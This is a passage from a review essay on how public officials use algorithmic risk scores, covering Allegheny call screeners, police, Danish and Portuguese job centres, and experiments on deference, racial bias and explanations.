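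Caution could also explain some of the aversion. Suppose Joan investigates whenever she sees a serious risk or the tool gives a high score. She will seem to defer to the tool when the score is high and seem averse to it when the score is low, although she follows the same rule each time. One of the American practitioners classed as averse said that a low score would never make them drop an investigation, which is what someone following Joan's rule would say.

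Few practitioners were likely to admit to deferring, also because it would have meant confessing to bad practice. The tools' designers, who set up the interviews, recommend artificing, and the American team had been told in training not to base decisions solely on the score.

### Watching call screeners in Allegheny County

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on about 37.5 hours of interviews and observation with nine call screeners and four supervisors who used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county had introduced in 2016. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20. A screener takes the call, runs the tool and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor then decides. If the score is 18 or more, a supervisor who wants to screen the call out must go through an override process and explain why in writing. According to *A Case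 for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the tool is meant to help identify high-risk families when the call itself doesn't give enough information.

Much of what the staff did fits Snow's description of artificing. In one case, the score seemed high because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the staff overrode it. In another, the score was low, but they sent someone to investigate because the caller had given worrying details about a visiting relative, on whom the tool had no data. Screeners also discounted high scores when they thought separated parents were reporting each other out of spite, since every new report can push the score up. All the supervisors and some of the screeners said the score helped when they were unsure. One screener said they followed it more when in a hurry, which is consistent with satisficing.

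After years of use, most of the staff still knew very little about how the tool worked. The county had deliberately told them little because the tool's designers and administrators feared that staff who knew the formula would manipulate the entries to get the score they wanted. So the staff investigated for themselves, betting on what a score would be before running the tool and sometimes running it with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

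The screeners had learned a good deal about how the score worked, but some of their beliefs were wrong. They correctly believed that repeated referrals raised the score. They also thought that adding people to a report raised it, which was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but adding children lowered it. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect on the score, then reran an old case with new allegations and watched the score go up. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the entries.

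These beliefs affected decisions. A screener who thinks a large family has inflated the score will mentally lower it, which is an adjustment in the wrong direction if the extra people are children.

Staff had little chance to improve the tool either. They could send comments about a score, but several said they only received explanations of why the score was right, and some had stopped sending comments. So at least two of Snow's conditions, understanding and a chance to modify, were mostly absent. Many of the staff distrusted the tool, and one said "I hate it". Based on Snow's account, one would expect aversion.

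Kawakami and colleagues found that staff who disliked the tool still followed it at times. Staff knew that an analytics team discussed overrides of the highest scores at monthly meetings. They knew of no official limit on overrides, but felt that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken one. Some said they sometimes accepted a high score against their own judgement so that nobody could accuse them of not using the tool. Overriding a score also meant writing an explanation that they doubted anyone would take seriously. This behaviour is close to that of the blame-avoiding official in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

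Pressure from managers isn't one of Snow's five conditions, perhaps because her tools were new and one of them was optional. Some of her interviewees feared that deference would grow once the tools became routine. The Allegheny staff, who had used their tool for about five years, believed they disagreed with it less than they used to.

Caseworkers, who carried out the investigations, also put pressure on supervisors by complaining about needless ones. They never saw the scores that had led to these investigations. One supervisor screened out a family with a score of 13 partly to spare caseworkers the work. A screener estimated that if the office simply followed the tool, the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers.

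Screeners mainly wanted to know whether the child was safe now, whereas the score estimates the risk of harmful outcomes over two years, such as removal of the child from home. The county intended the longer view to complement theirs, but the staff weren't sure how to combine the two. A screener who closes a case with a score of 17 because there is no immediate danger may fully trust the score as an estimate of long-term risk but think that risk is the wrong basis for the decision. The closure would look like aversion in a log, but better training in how the tool works wouldn't change the screener's decision.

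A screener whom Kawakami and colleagues call C1 told them in an interview that the score had never led C1 to change a recommendation. But the researchers had watched C1 prepare to screen a call out, see a high score, and recommend an investigation instead, saying "I have to recommend it", although the score was not high enough to make an investigation mandatory. This is the most useful observation for judging other interview studies, because it suggests that officials' accounts of how they use a score may be wrong.

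C1 may have forgotten the switch, or may have thought of it as following a rule rather than changing their mind, so they weren't necessarily being dishonest. But Snow classed people as averse if they said the tool had no impact on their decisions, so Snow would probably have put C1 in that group based on the interview alone.

This is one incident, and the researchers saw only 21 decisions in which it could have happened. Seven of the 32 calls they watched led to a recommendation made with the tool, and two supervisors made another 14 decisions with it in an hour and a half. The incident shows that people can misreport how a score affects them, but 21 decisions are too few to estimate how often they do.

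### Police, courts and job centres

In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2020) report on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court in the United States. Staff at both resented predictive tools because they feared losing their professional skills and being watched more closely by managers. They resisted by dragging their feet and obscuring data. Brayne and Christin conclude that the tools moved discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation rather than removing it.

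Something similar happened on a small scale in Allegheny. One worker, who believed the type of allegation affected the score, told Kawakami and colleagues about not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" if that would raise it unfairly. Suppose Joan leaves a box unticked for this reason and gets 14 instead of 17. She then closes the case, and the log shows that she followed the tool, although she had used her own judgement before it produced any advice. Ignoring, deferring and artificing describe what officials do with a score once they have it, so none of these terms covers what Joan did. It is an example of the discretion that Pääkkönen and colleagues describe.

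It also complicates the advice to let staff modify a tool. Unlike the kind of feedback the dashboard user gave in the pilot project, an unticked box isn't visible to everyone, and it can mislead the next person who reads the file.

Danish caseworkers who help unemployed people find work described another use of advice. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, held a workshop for about 35 caseworkers from different public services. The participants discussed an imaginary 40-year-old with arthritis and early signs of depression, and voted on whether an algorithm should make each of four decisions in the case, advise on it, or not be used. Nine voted to let the algorithm decide whether to request medical records, 14 wanted it to advise, and nobody wanted to exclude it. They were warier about moving the person to a less demanding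 internship, and seven of 21 wanted no algorithm used for that decision.

To the workshop participants, requesting records seemed simple and almost automatic. It seemed harder when Flügge and colleagues interviewed job centre caseworkers about real clients. One, who had recently met a client in a psychiatric hospital, pointed out that doctors are sometimes still working out a diagnosis. Others explained that a client may take the request as a sign of distrust, so asking too early can damage the relationship. Flügge and colleagues conclude that caseworkers, too, can oversimplify their decisions when they think about them in the abstract. The difference between the workshop and the interviews may be partly due to who was asked, since only nine or ten of the workshop participants had worked in a job centre. It is still a reason for caution about vignettes, especially about answers from people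 who have never used the tool.

The workshop was mostly about imagined software. Denmark had a real algorithm that predicted which newly unemployed people would stay out of work for a long time, but caseworkers struggled to understand its predictions and didn't see what they were for.

Caseworkers often wanted an algorithm to support them in an argument. Managers have to approve the cost of a medical report, and a recommendation from the software would strengthen the caseworker's request. It could also help persuade a client to accept an internship. A caseworker who uses advice this way may already have decided what to do, and will cite the software only when its recommendation supports that decision. An observer who sees only those cases will think the caseworker follows the software's advice closely.

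### What people leave out and observers can't see

Interviews depend on officials knowing what influenced them and being willing to say so. C1 either didn't know what the influence was or didn't think it counted. Officials who obscure data to escape a manager's attention have good reason not to tell a researcher, especially if the tool's designers arranged the researcher's visit.

Interviewing people one at a time can also hide how they decide together. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a Colorado county where a team of screeners usually reviews each referral and decides after one or two minutes of discussion. The researchers watched them work without a predictive tool. Snow's American practitioners also discussed cases in team meetings, and two of the four were artificing while the other two were averse. If people like these sit in the same meeting, nobody can predict from their individual labels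 whether the team will follow the score. Even in Allegheny, where the official procedure assigns each call to one screener and one supervisor, people in the open office discussed puzzling scores with whoever was nearby.

Observers can see these discussions and notice when a screener changes a recommendation, but they can't see the reason for the change. C1's switch is informative mainly because C1 explained it. Kawakami and colleagues asked staff to think aloud while they worked, which helps reveal their reasons but may also change what they do. A screener who would normally glance at a score of 13 and forget it has to form an opinion about it if a researcher is waiting to hear one. Staff who know that a visitor is taking notes may also read files more carefully than usual.

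Fieldworkers can at least learn things that never reach the official record. In another paper on a Danish job centre, Hildebrandt and his co-authors describe informal classifications that caseworkers use to make unemployed people fit the formal categories. The recording system is based on the assumption that each classification has a stable explanation, but the caseworkers don't see their work that way. An analyst with only the records would see the category but not how the caseworker arrived at it.

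Interviews and observation can reveal more together if researchers observe first and ask afterwards. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), researchers attended an agency's meetings and noted when people seemed to like a tool, dislike it or complain about its misuse, then asked about what they had seen in 20 interviews. People are much less likely to answer wrongly when asked about a specific decision ("Why did you change that recommendation on Tuesday?") than when asked a general question ("Does the score ever change your mind?").

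Even so, none of these researchers followed families or clients for long enough to learn whether an override had been right. They also worked only in agencies that gave them access. Snow found British local authorities reluctant to take part because the press was already scrutinising their use of algorithms, and Kawakami and colleagues note that few public agencies admit researchers. An agency where staff follow a bad tool without objecting, or haven't opened it for months, has little reason to let researchers observe.

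## Experiments comparing machine advice with human advice

An experiment can show what influences people without asking them to explain themselves. C1, the Allegheny screener, said in an interview that the score had never changed a recommendation. If researchers had shown 200 screeners the same call, with a high score for half of them and a low score for the rest, they could have measured the score's influence by comparing the two groups' decisions.

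In a vignette experiment, everyone reads the same short written case, except for one detail that the researchers vary at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in experience, prejudice and everything else, so any difference in their decisions comes from either that detail or luck. To study deference to machines, researchers give everyone the same advice but tell some participants it came from a machine and others that it came from a person. To study prejudice, they change the name of the person the advice is about. Snow also used vignettes, but to prompt discussion, without randomly varying any details.

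### Choosing which teacher to dismiss

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a high school's board. The school had hired three teachers for a trial period, and each participant had to choose which teacher's contract not to renew. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens do make such decisions.

For each teacher, participants saw a short evaluation by a personnel officer, which was positive, mixed or negative, and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well the teacher would perform. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

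The score and the evaluation always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a positive or mixed evaluation, while the teacher with the negative evaluation had scored 6 or 8. Participants counted as following the score if they dismissed the teacher with the 4.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the experiment twice with citizens and once with civil servants. They expected people to follow the algorithm's advice more often than the consultants' advice.

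| Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58 to 1.58) |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75 to 1.80) |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34 to 0.83) |

The odds ratio is the odds of following the algorithm divided by the odds of following the consultants. A ratio of 1 means the label made no difference. The interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

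Citizens treated the algorithm and the consultants almost identically. Civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, the opposite of what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted. In every group, between 77% and 89% of participants dismissed the teacher with the negative evaluation.

### What "no extra deference" means

The results for citizens rule out a large difference in how often people followed the algorithm and the consultants, but not a modest one. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc pooled the two groups of citizens, 11.1% had followed the algorithm and 10.5% the consultants, with an interval for the odds ratio of 0.77 to 1.48. If 10.5% of people follow consultants, this interval is consistent with about 8% to 15% following an algorithm.

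The experiment also can't show whether people defer too much. Suppose that, whether the advice comes from software or a consultant, staff in one office accept 90 of every 100 bad recommendations and staff in another accept only 5. The odds ratio is 1 in both offices, even though the first has a serious problem with deference to both sources.

Skitka and colleagues compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, so they could count the errors that the aid had caused. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that a comparison with no advice can't isolate the effect of the algorithm, since people might respond in the same way to a number from a human expert. Their comparison with human advice is more useful to an agency that plans to replace its consultants with software and needs to know whether staff will treat the two differently, while an agency that has neither needs to know how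 getting any advice at all changes decisions.

The school task also has no right answer, because the teachers are imaginary. Participants had no information about how accurate the personnel officer was. If the scores were 95% accurate and personnel officers were often wrong, most participants dismissed the wrong teacher and should have followed the score more. If personnel officers knew their teachers well, even 11% may have been too many.

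The score also had very little effect on participants' choices. In the algorithm group of the first study, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with a score of 4, and 11.2% dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Some participants who seemed to follow the algorithm may therefore have been careless or had other reasons for their choice. A label might matter more when people are torn between the advice and the other evidence.

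This may help explain why Logg and colleagues, who also changed only the label, found that people gave an algorithm's advice more weight. Their participants weighed the advice against their own guess, with no personnel officer contradicting it. In the photograph task, the human advice also came from other people rather than from consultants with a claimed accuracy of 95%. People might well prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's guess without preferring it to an expert's opinion.

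### Does the teacher's name matter?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person being judged. In the March 2020 study and the civil servants' study, the teacher with the 4 had either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch citizens of Moroccan background. The analysis included only participants of Dutch descent (792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants).

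| Who dismissed the teacher with the 4 | Dutch surname | El Amrani |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, advised by an algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, advised by consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, advised by an algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, advised by consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both advisers, 12.3% of citizens dismissed El Amrani and 8.6% dismissed the teacher with a Dutch surname (odds ratio 1.50, confidence interval 0.95 to 2.40). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this difference as significant because they had predicted its direction and so used a one-sided test (p = 0.042). It is not significant on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). It was also not significant when they excluded people who hadn't read the task properly, which narrowed the gap to 9.5% against 7%.

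Most of the gap came from the people advised by consultants, although the researchers had expected algorithms to make selective adherence worse, because a seemingly objective number might make people feel free to act on a prejudice. The difference between the advisers could be chance (p = 0.147), so the study gives little support to the idea that algorithms make this bias worse. It also doesn't give strong evidence that the bias exists with algorithms, because the gap there was only one percentage point.

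The design also makes it hard to separate selective adherence from ordinary discrimination, because El Amrani always had the lowest score. Someone who wanted to get rid of El Amrani regardless of the score would make the same choice as someone who trusted the score more because it confirmed a stereotype. To tell them apart, researchers would need another version of the task in which El Amrani had an 8, or in which nobody had a score.

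In the third study, the teacher's name affected civil servants and citizens in opposite ways. The civil servants were less likely to dismiss El Amrani than a teacher with a Dutch surname (odds ratio 0.57, interval 0.35 to 0.91).

### The scandal as an explanation

The civil servants answered the survey a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an algorithm that took nationality into account when flagging families for scrutiny. A third of the participants brought up the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible explanation for both results is that the scandal had made civil servants wary of algorithms and more alert to discrimination.

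The figures fit this account fairly well. Civil servants followed the consultants nearly as often as citizens did (8.6% against 10.5%), but they followed the algorithm less than half as often (4.8% against 11.1%). If they simply cared more than citizens about a colleague's written evaluation, they should have discounted both advisers.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc separately analysed the 498 civil servants who didn't know that public bodies used algorithms. In this group, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants. The difference could be due to chance, but a real difference is also harder to detect in a smaller group. The odds ratio is about 0.77, which is still within the interval for all civil servants. If these 498 people were split evenly between the two advisers, the figures for the other civil servants would be about 3.6% and 8.5%. By a rough calculation, the contrast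 between the two groups could also be due to chance. Civil servants who follow news about algorithms may also have been more sceptical to begin with.

The civil servants' study also differed from the citizens' studies in other ways. The civil servants were older (55 on average, compared with 47), more of them were men, and more had higher education. All of them saw the version of the task with the sharpest conflict, in which the teacher with the 4 had the best evaluation. They also belonged to a survey panel that the Dutch government owns and uses, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc accept that this may plausibly have made them keener to appear unprejudiced. The researchers doubt that professional training made civil servants less biased, because other studies have often found discrimination among trained officials.

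The design can't distinguish between these explanations. Surveying a group of citizens in the same month would have helped, since the scandal was national news. If citizens had also turned against the algorithm and stopped singling out El Amrani, the scandal would be a much better explanation than anything peculiar to civil servants. Researchers could also remind a random half of the participants about the scandal before they decide, though this would work poorly if everyone was already thinking about it.

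### Risk scores and race

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc based their hypothesis partly on American experiments with risk scores for criminal defendants. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers to each assess 25 defendants whom courts had released before trial, estimating the chance that each defendant had been rearrested or had failed to appear in court. The defendants were real, so Green and Chen knew the outcomes and could pay participants for accuracy. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw the estimate of a risk tool that used age, type of offence, and previous arrests, convictions and failures to appear.

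The tool made people more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the tool. Participants without the tool assigned a risk of at least 50% to 17.7% of the defendants who had done nothing wrong after release. Participants who saw the tool's estimate did so for 14.8% of these defendants, and the tool itself did so for 10.1%. Of the 156 participants who described their strategy in the exit survey, the ten who said they had followed the tool completely earned the most on average, and the nine who said they had ignored it earned the least.

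The participants saw the same five facts that the tool used, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had almost nothing to add. Joan has the teacher's account to add, so this result doesn't mean that she would do best to obey her tool.

To measure the tool's influence, Green and Chen compared the average estimates for each defendant in the two groups:

influence = (estimate with tool − estimate without tool) ÷ (tool's estimate − estimate without tool)

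This measure of influence is like Logg's weight on advice, except that it compares two groups of people instead of one person's guesses before and after seeing the advice. The average influence was 0.61. When the tool's estimate was lower than the unaided participants' estimate, it had the same influence whatever the defendant's race. When the tool's estimate was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants.

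The gap, which Green and Chen describe as 25.9% more influence, can make only a small difference to the estimates themselves. If people without the tool put a defendant's risk at 30% and the tool's estimate is 40%, an influence of 0.68 moves their estimate to about 37%, and one of 0.54 moves it to about 35%. Across the experiment, estimates rose by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a difference that could have been chance (p = 0.076). The difference was clearly significant when Green and Chen counted every prediction separately, but that method treats 25 predictions by the same person as unrelated.

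Participants also went above the tool's estimate more often for black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white defendants (22%). Here, though, race itself had no significant effect once Green and Chen accounted for the defendants' other characteristics. People raised their estimates for defendants with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, and black defendants had more of these on average.

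The tool had already used those records, so participants were double counting them, as Joan does with earlier referrals. People who double count can treat two groups unequally without reacting to race, and training them to recognise prejudice wouldn't correct this. But race had a significant effect on the tool's influence when its estimate was higher than the participants' own, even after similar adjustments, so double counting is probably not the whole explanation.

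This evidence on race is weaker than evidence from an experiment that changes only a surname. Real defendants differ in many ways, and Green and Chen could adjust only for the differences they had recorded. They also had no group that received the same estimates from a human expert, so the experiment can't show whether people react unequally to algorithms in particular.

Participants were poor judges of the tool's accuracy, and those who were more confident in their own predictions did worse. But they could generally tell how strongly the tool had influenced them, whereas C1 either couldn't tell or didn't say so. It may be easier to notice a number's influence when making 25 quick guesses for money than when deciding about a family.

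The racial pattern doesn't appear in every experiment. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports that an earlier experiment of this kind found it however the advice was presented. In a new experiment, however, people using a system that had learned when to offer advice had a smaller gap in error rates between black and white defendants than the risk algorithm had on its own. They raised fewer false alarms about black defendants than the algorithm did, but missed more of the black defendants who went on to break the terms of release.

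### Better predictions, different priorities

All these participants had to predict risk, but a judge also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, studied how scores affect that decision. Their 2,140 participants, again ordinary people, made simulated decisions about detaining defendants before trial or giving out government loans.

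People who saw a risk score weighed risk differently in their decisions. In the pretrial task, they became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loans task, they became more risk-averse and gave 8.3% less aid. According to Green and Chen, these changes counteracted the benefits of more accurate predictions.

The official in McLaughlin and Spiess's model also changes her threshold when a tool is present, but she does so because she fears blame. These participants had nobody to blame them, and seeing the risk as a number may have been enough to make them give it more weight relative to the defendant's liberty or the borrower's need. An agency that checked only whether its staff predicted more accurately would miss this effect.

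### Overseeing a discriminatory tool

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight stops a discriminatory tool from producing discriminatory decisions. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. The participants were not public officials, but many used decision tools at work.

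The researchers first had 528 members of the public, who became the applicants, do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had got right or how much money the applicant had repaid.

One group of professionals had no tool. A second had a "generic" tool, which used applicants' gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A third had a "fair" tool, which used neither characteristic. The researchers told the professionals which tool they had and warned users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

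Despite the warning, the professionals followed both tools equally often, and neither very often. Even when a tool rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either tool, but those with a tool earned no more than those without.

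The unit that ran the study has described this result in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were equally likely to follow a tool whether or not it was programmed for fairness. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only the second might think that professionals generally deferred to a biased tool.

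The tools still changed who got the job or the loan. Without a tool, the professionals favoured women over men. The fair tool removed that preference, and the generic tool reversed it. The generic tool also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair tool did not remove bias by nationality. A tool can have this effect even if it influences each choice only slightly, as long as the influence is always in the same direction.

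Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic tool more often when it favoured the same kind of candidate as they did. This isn't necessarily selective adherence, because a recruiter who always picks the man will agree with a tool that favours men more often than a recruiter who always picks the woman, even if neither looks at the tool. A better test is whether people's own preferences affect their choices more when they have a tool, and Gaudeul and colleagues found that they did not. The tool's bias seems to have added to the professionals' own biases without making anyone feel freer to discriminate. A related experiment tested whether Dutch police officers trusted recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement.

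Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, say their study overturns the assumption that human oversight will automatically counteract a tool's bias. The study does show that having a human make the final choice isn't enough to counteract bias, but it is less clear how well people would do with better instructions. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they needed more guidance on when to override a recommendation, and couldn't judge the tool or themselves without learning how their choices had turned out. They also said they generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness.

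### What a written case leaves out

In the Dutch school task, the score and the evaluation appeared side by side in one small table. Participants didn't have to look for evidence against the score, so the experiment could test whether they dismissed contrary evidence but not whether they failed to look for it. Skitka's students had to check their gauges while busy with another task, and they often didn't. Joan similarly has to open an old file or ring a doctor to find out that the score is wrong.

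The participants also had plenty of time. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc excluded citizens who finished in less than three minutes or failed an attention check. This is sensible in a survey, but it removes the people who behaved most like an official rushing through cases. If officials use a score as a shortcut when they are busy, an experiment without time pressure will underestimate how often they follow it.

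Each participant decided alone, whereas a real school board discusses its decisions and an Allegheny screener has a supervisor. Participants also faced no inquiry for ignoring the score. Green and Chen paid people for accuracy, and in effect so did the Joint Research Centre, but neither added a penalty for wrongly overriding the tool. These experiments therefore don't measure how much the extra blame in McLaughlin and Spiess's model matters.

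Some of the conditions missing from these experiments could make officials defer less to a score. A caseworker who has met the family has better reasons to override it than someone reading three lines about a stranger, and she may care more about the result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc modelled their task on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite a good record. Only about one in ten citizens made the same choice as her employer when deciding for an imaginary school. Wysocki's case is well known because it went so badly, so it can't show how often real employers follow a score against other evidence.

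Most of the school board's participants had also never used such a score, while officials may use one every day for years. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect people could become more deferential as they gain experience with tools that usually work, and suggest testing this by having participants use the same algorithm repeatedly.

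## Experiments on explanation, control and accountability

Snow named five conditions that seemed to influence how practitioners used their tools: whether they understood the tool, how they viewed human judgement, whether they saw value in the tool, whether they could modify it, and how well its output matched their expectations. Interviews couldn't show whether these conditions caused the use or followed from it, but experiments can test this by changing one condition at a time.

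Even then, a change that makes people follow a tool more often may not improve their decisions. Suppose new training persuades both Joan and Colin to follow every recommendation from the tool, which is right in 80 of 100 cases. Colin, who had been overriding it at random, would go from about 68 right decisions to 80, but Joan would drop from 88 to 80. The agency's log would record the same increase in how often they followed the tool's advice.

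### Giving reasons for the advice

Agencies can try to improve understanding by having the software explain its recommendations. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested this on 124 Dutch police officers, using a mock tool based on one the Dutch police were developing. Each officer read up to three short crime reports (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and, for each one, chose which of two places on a map to go to to help close off the area. The tool predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of the two places.

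The experiment randomly varied two features of the recommendation in a two-by-two design. The first was whether the recommended place matched officers' professional judgement or went against it, which the researchers determined from earlier interviews with police. For example, officers had said that cash-machine robbers almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so the matching place in that case was near the motorway. The second was whether the recommendation came with a short reason. Officers then rated how far they trusted the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. Most officers completed more than one case, giving 294 ratings in total.

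| Average trust in the recommendation | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| It matched officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| It went against officers' judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Selten and colleagues estimated that giving a reason raised trust by 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.40. The effect was not significant, but the interval is too wide to rule one out. Its upper end is close to the 0.38-point increase from matching the officers' judgement.

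The reasons also couldn't help officers tell good advice from bad. If the tool recommended the place near the motorway, the reason given was that robbers often flee that way. If it recommended the other place, the reason was that the suspects couldn't then escape into the neighbouring town. Both reasons sound sensible, but neither shows how often the tool is right or what information it has. Snow's interviewees who understood their tools knew which data went into them, so this experiment tested only a small part of the first condition.

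In a field experiment at a public employment service, counsellors working with real clients received fuller explanations. The papers on the experiment don't name the country, but the software's screens were in Portuguese. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) reports that Portugal's employment agency uses a tool to rate each unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. Counsellors then choose help for each person, such as retraining or job-search classes.

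The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 at six job centres with 156 counsellors. All the counsellors saw a rating and a score from a tool trained on 95 facts about the client and the job centre. At three of the centres, chosen at random, the screen also listed the six facts that had contributed most to the rating. The counsellor kept or changed the rating, then reported how confident they were. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on which clients had become long-term unemployed, so they could check the counsellors' decisions, which wasn't possible in the police experiment.

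*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) reports that explanations of the model's outputs made counsellors slightly more confident but had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions. An agency shouldn't welcome extra confidence if the decisions are no better.

Staff ask for this kind of explanation. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* reports that child-welfare screeners in Colorado cared more about how each factor, such as a child's age, influenced a prediction than about how the model computed it. The employment counsellors had a list of such factors, but it didn't noticeably help them.

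Part of the problem may be how the software makes the list. It used SHAP, which estimates each fact's contribution by averaging how far the prediction moves when that fact is added to every possible combination of the others. Facts that overlap share the credit. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?*, point out that an important fact can therefore rank lower because the tool also uses others that depend on it. They add that people easily mistake an explanation of the tool for an explanation of the world. If Joan's screen listed "three earlier referrals" as a reason for a score of 17, she might think the referrals had put the child in danger, when the list only showed that they had raised the score.

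A list of reasons could still help Joan by showing her that the tool had already counted the referrals and she shouldn't add them again. Neither experiment tested whether explanations reduce double counting.

### Advice that matches what officials already think

The police officers trusted a recommendation more if it matched their own judgement, by 0.38 points on the seven-point scale (interval 0.13 to 0.62). Selten and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but an unbiased officer would also trust matching advice more. Suppose an officer working alone and the tool each pick the right one of two places 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, both are right 49 times and both are wrong 9 times, so when they agree, the tool is right in 49 of 58 cases, or 84%. When they disagree, it is right only half the time. An officer who trusted the tool equally in both situations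 would be ignoring their own knowledge. Since the crimes were imaginary and neither place was the right answer, the experiment can't show whether officers trusted matching advice too much.

It is also less clear that officers followed matching advice more often. Selten and colleagues conclude that they did, but they tested this in two steps. They found that officers trusted matching advice more, and that officers who reported more trust were more likely to go where the tool recommended. The second finding is an association, because the study did not assign trust at random. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 1.28 times the odds of following the tool. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, a 0.38-point difference in trust would raise the share of officers who follow it from about 57% to 59%.

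The researchers also had a group of officers choose a place without any recommendation. Comparing this group with the others would have shown more directly how far the advice changed decisions, but the researchers left the group out of the analysis because it wasn't relevant to their hypotheses.

The employment experiment has better evidence on what happens when officials and a tool disagree. The tool associated a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors seemed to believe the opposite, since they tended to lower graduates' risk ratings. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,728 cases the tool had rated high-risk. The counsellors' final ratings were right less often at centres with explanations than at centres without them. The gap was 3.5 percentage points when college education wasn't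 one of the listed reasons and about 14 points when it was.

Most of the additional drop came from cases where counsellors changed the tool's rating. Wan and colleagues suggest that the list drew counsellors' attention to the one fact they disagreed with and away from everything else about the client. Suppose a 58-year-old graduate has been out of work for months and the tool rates him high-risk. A counsellor who sees only the rating may think about his age. If the screen gives his degree as a reason, she may decide that the tool has made an obvious mistake and lower the rating.

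In a 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues found that explanations sharing at least four facts with counsellors' own way of judging risk raised the counsellors' relative confidence by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, compared with explanations that shared none. The effect shrank to 0.03 points when the comparison was with explanations that shared up to two facts.

The finding about graduates needs some caution because it comes from one group of cases in an experiment that found a negligible effect overall, and six job centres are few enough for local differences to matter. It is harder for local differences to explain the gap between cases with and without college education, because each centre had both, although graduates' job prospects may also vary from place to place. The pandemic also began halfway through the experiment and probably kept some people out of work who would otherwise have found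 jobs, which would make the counsellors' optimism look less justified than it was.

The same data suggest that counsellors overrode the tool badly even without explanations. At the centres that had none, and in cases where college education wouldn't have appeared on the list, ratings counsellors changed were right 43 percentage points less often than ratings they kept, for clients with similar scores. So unless the ratings they kept were right more than 93% of the time, most of these overrides replaced a correct rating with a wrong one.

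Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, found that counsellors in Flanders appeared to have valuable private information about job seekers. Wan and colleagues also accept that officials' beliefs may contain information that the tool lacks, and that an organisation can't know in advance whether a disagreement will improve decisions. An agency that wants staff to use the tool more could hide reasons they are likely to dispute, but Joan would then lose her best chance of noticing that a score rests on something she knows to be false, such as a father's presence in a home he has left.

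### Showing people their own results and the tool's

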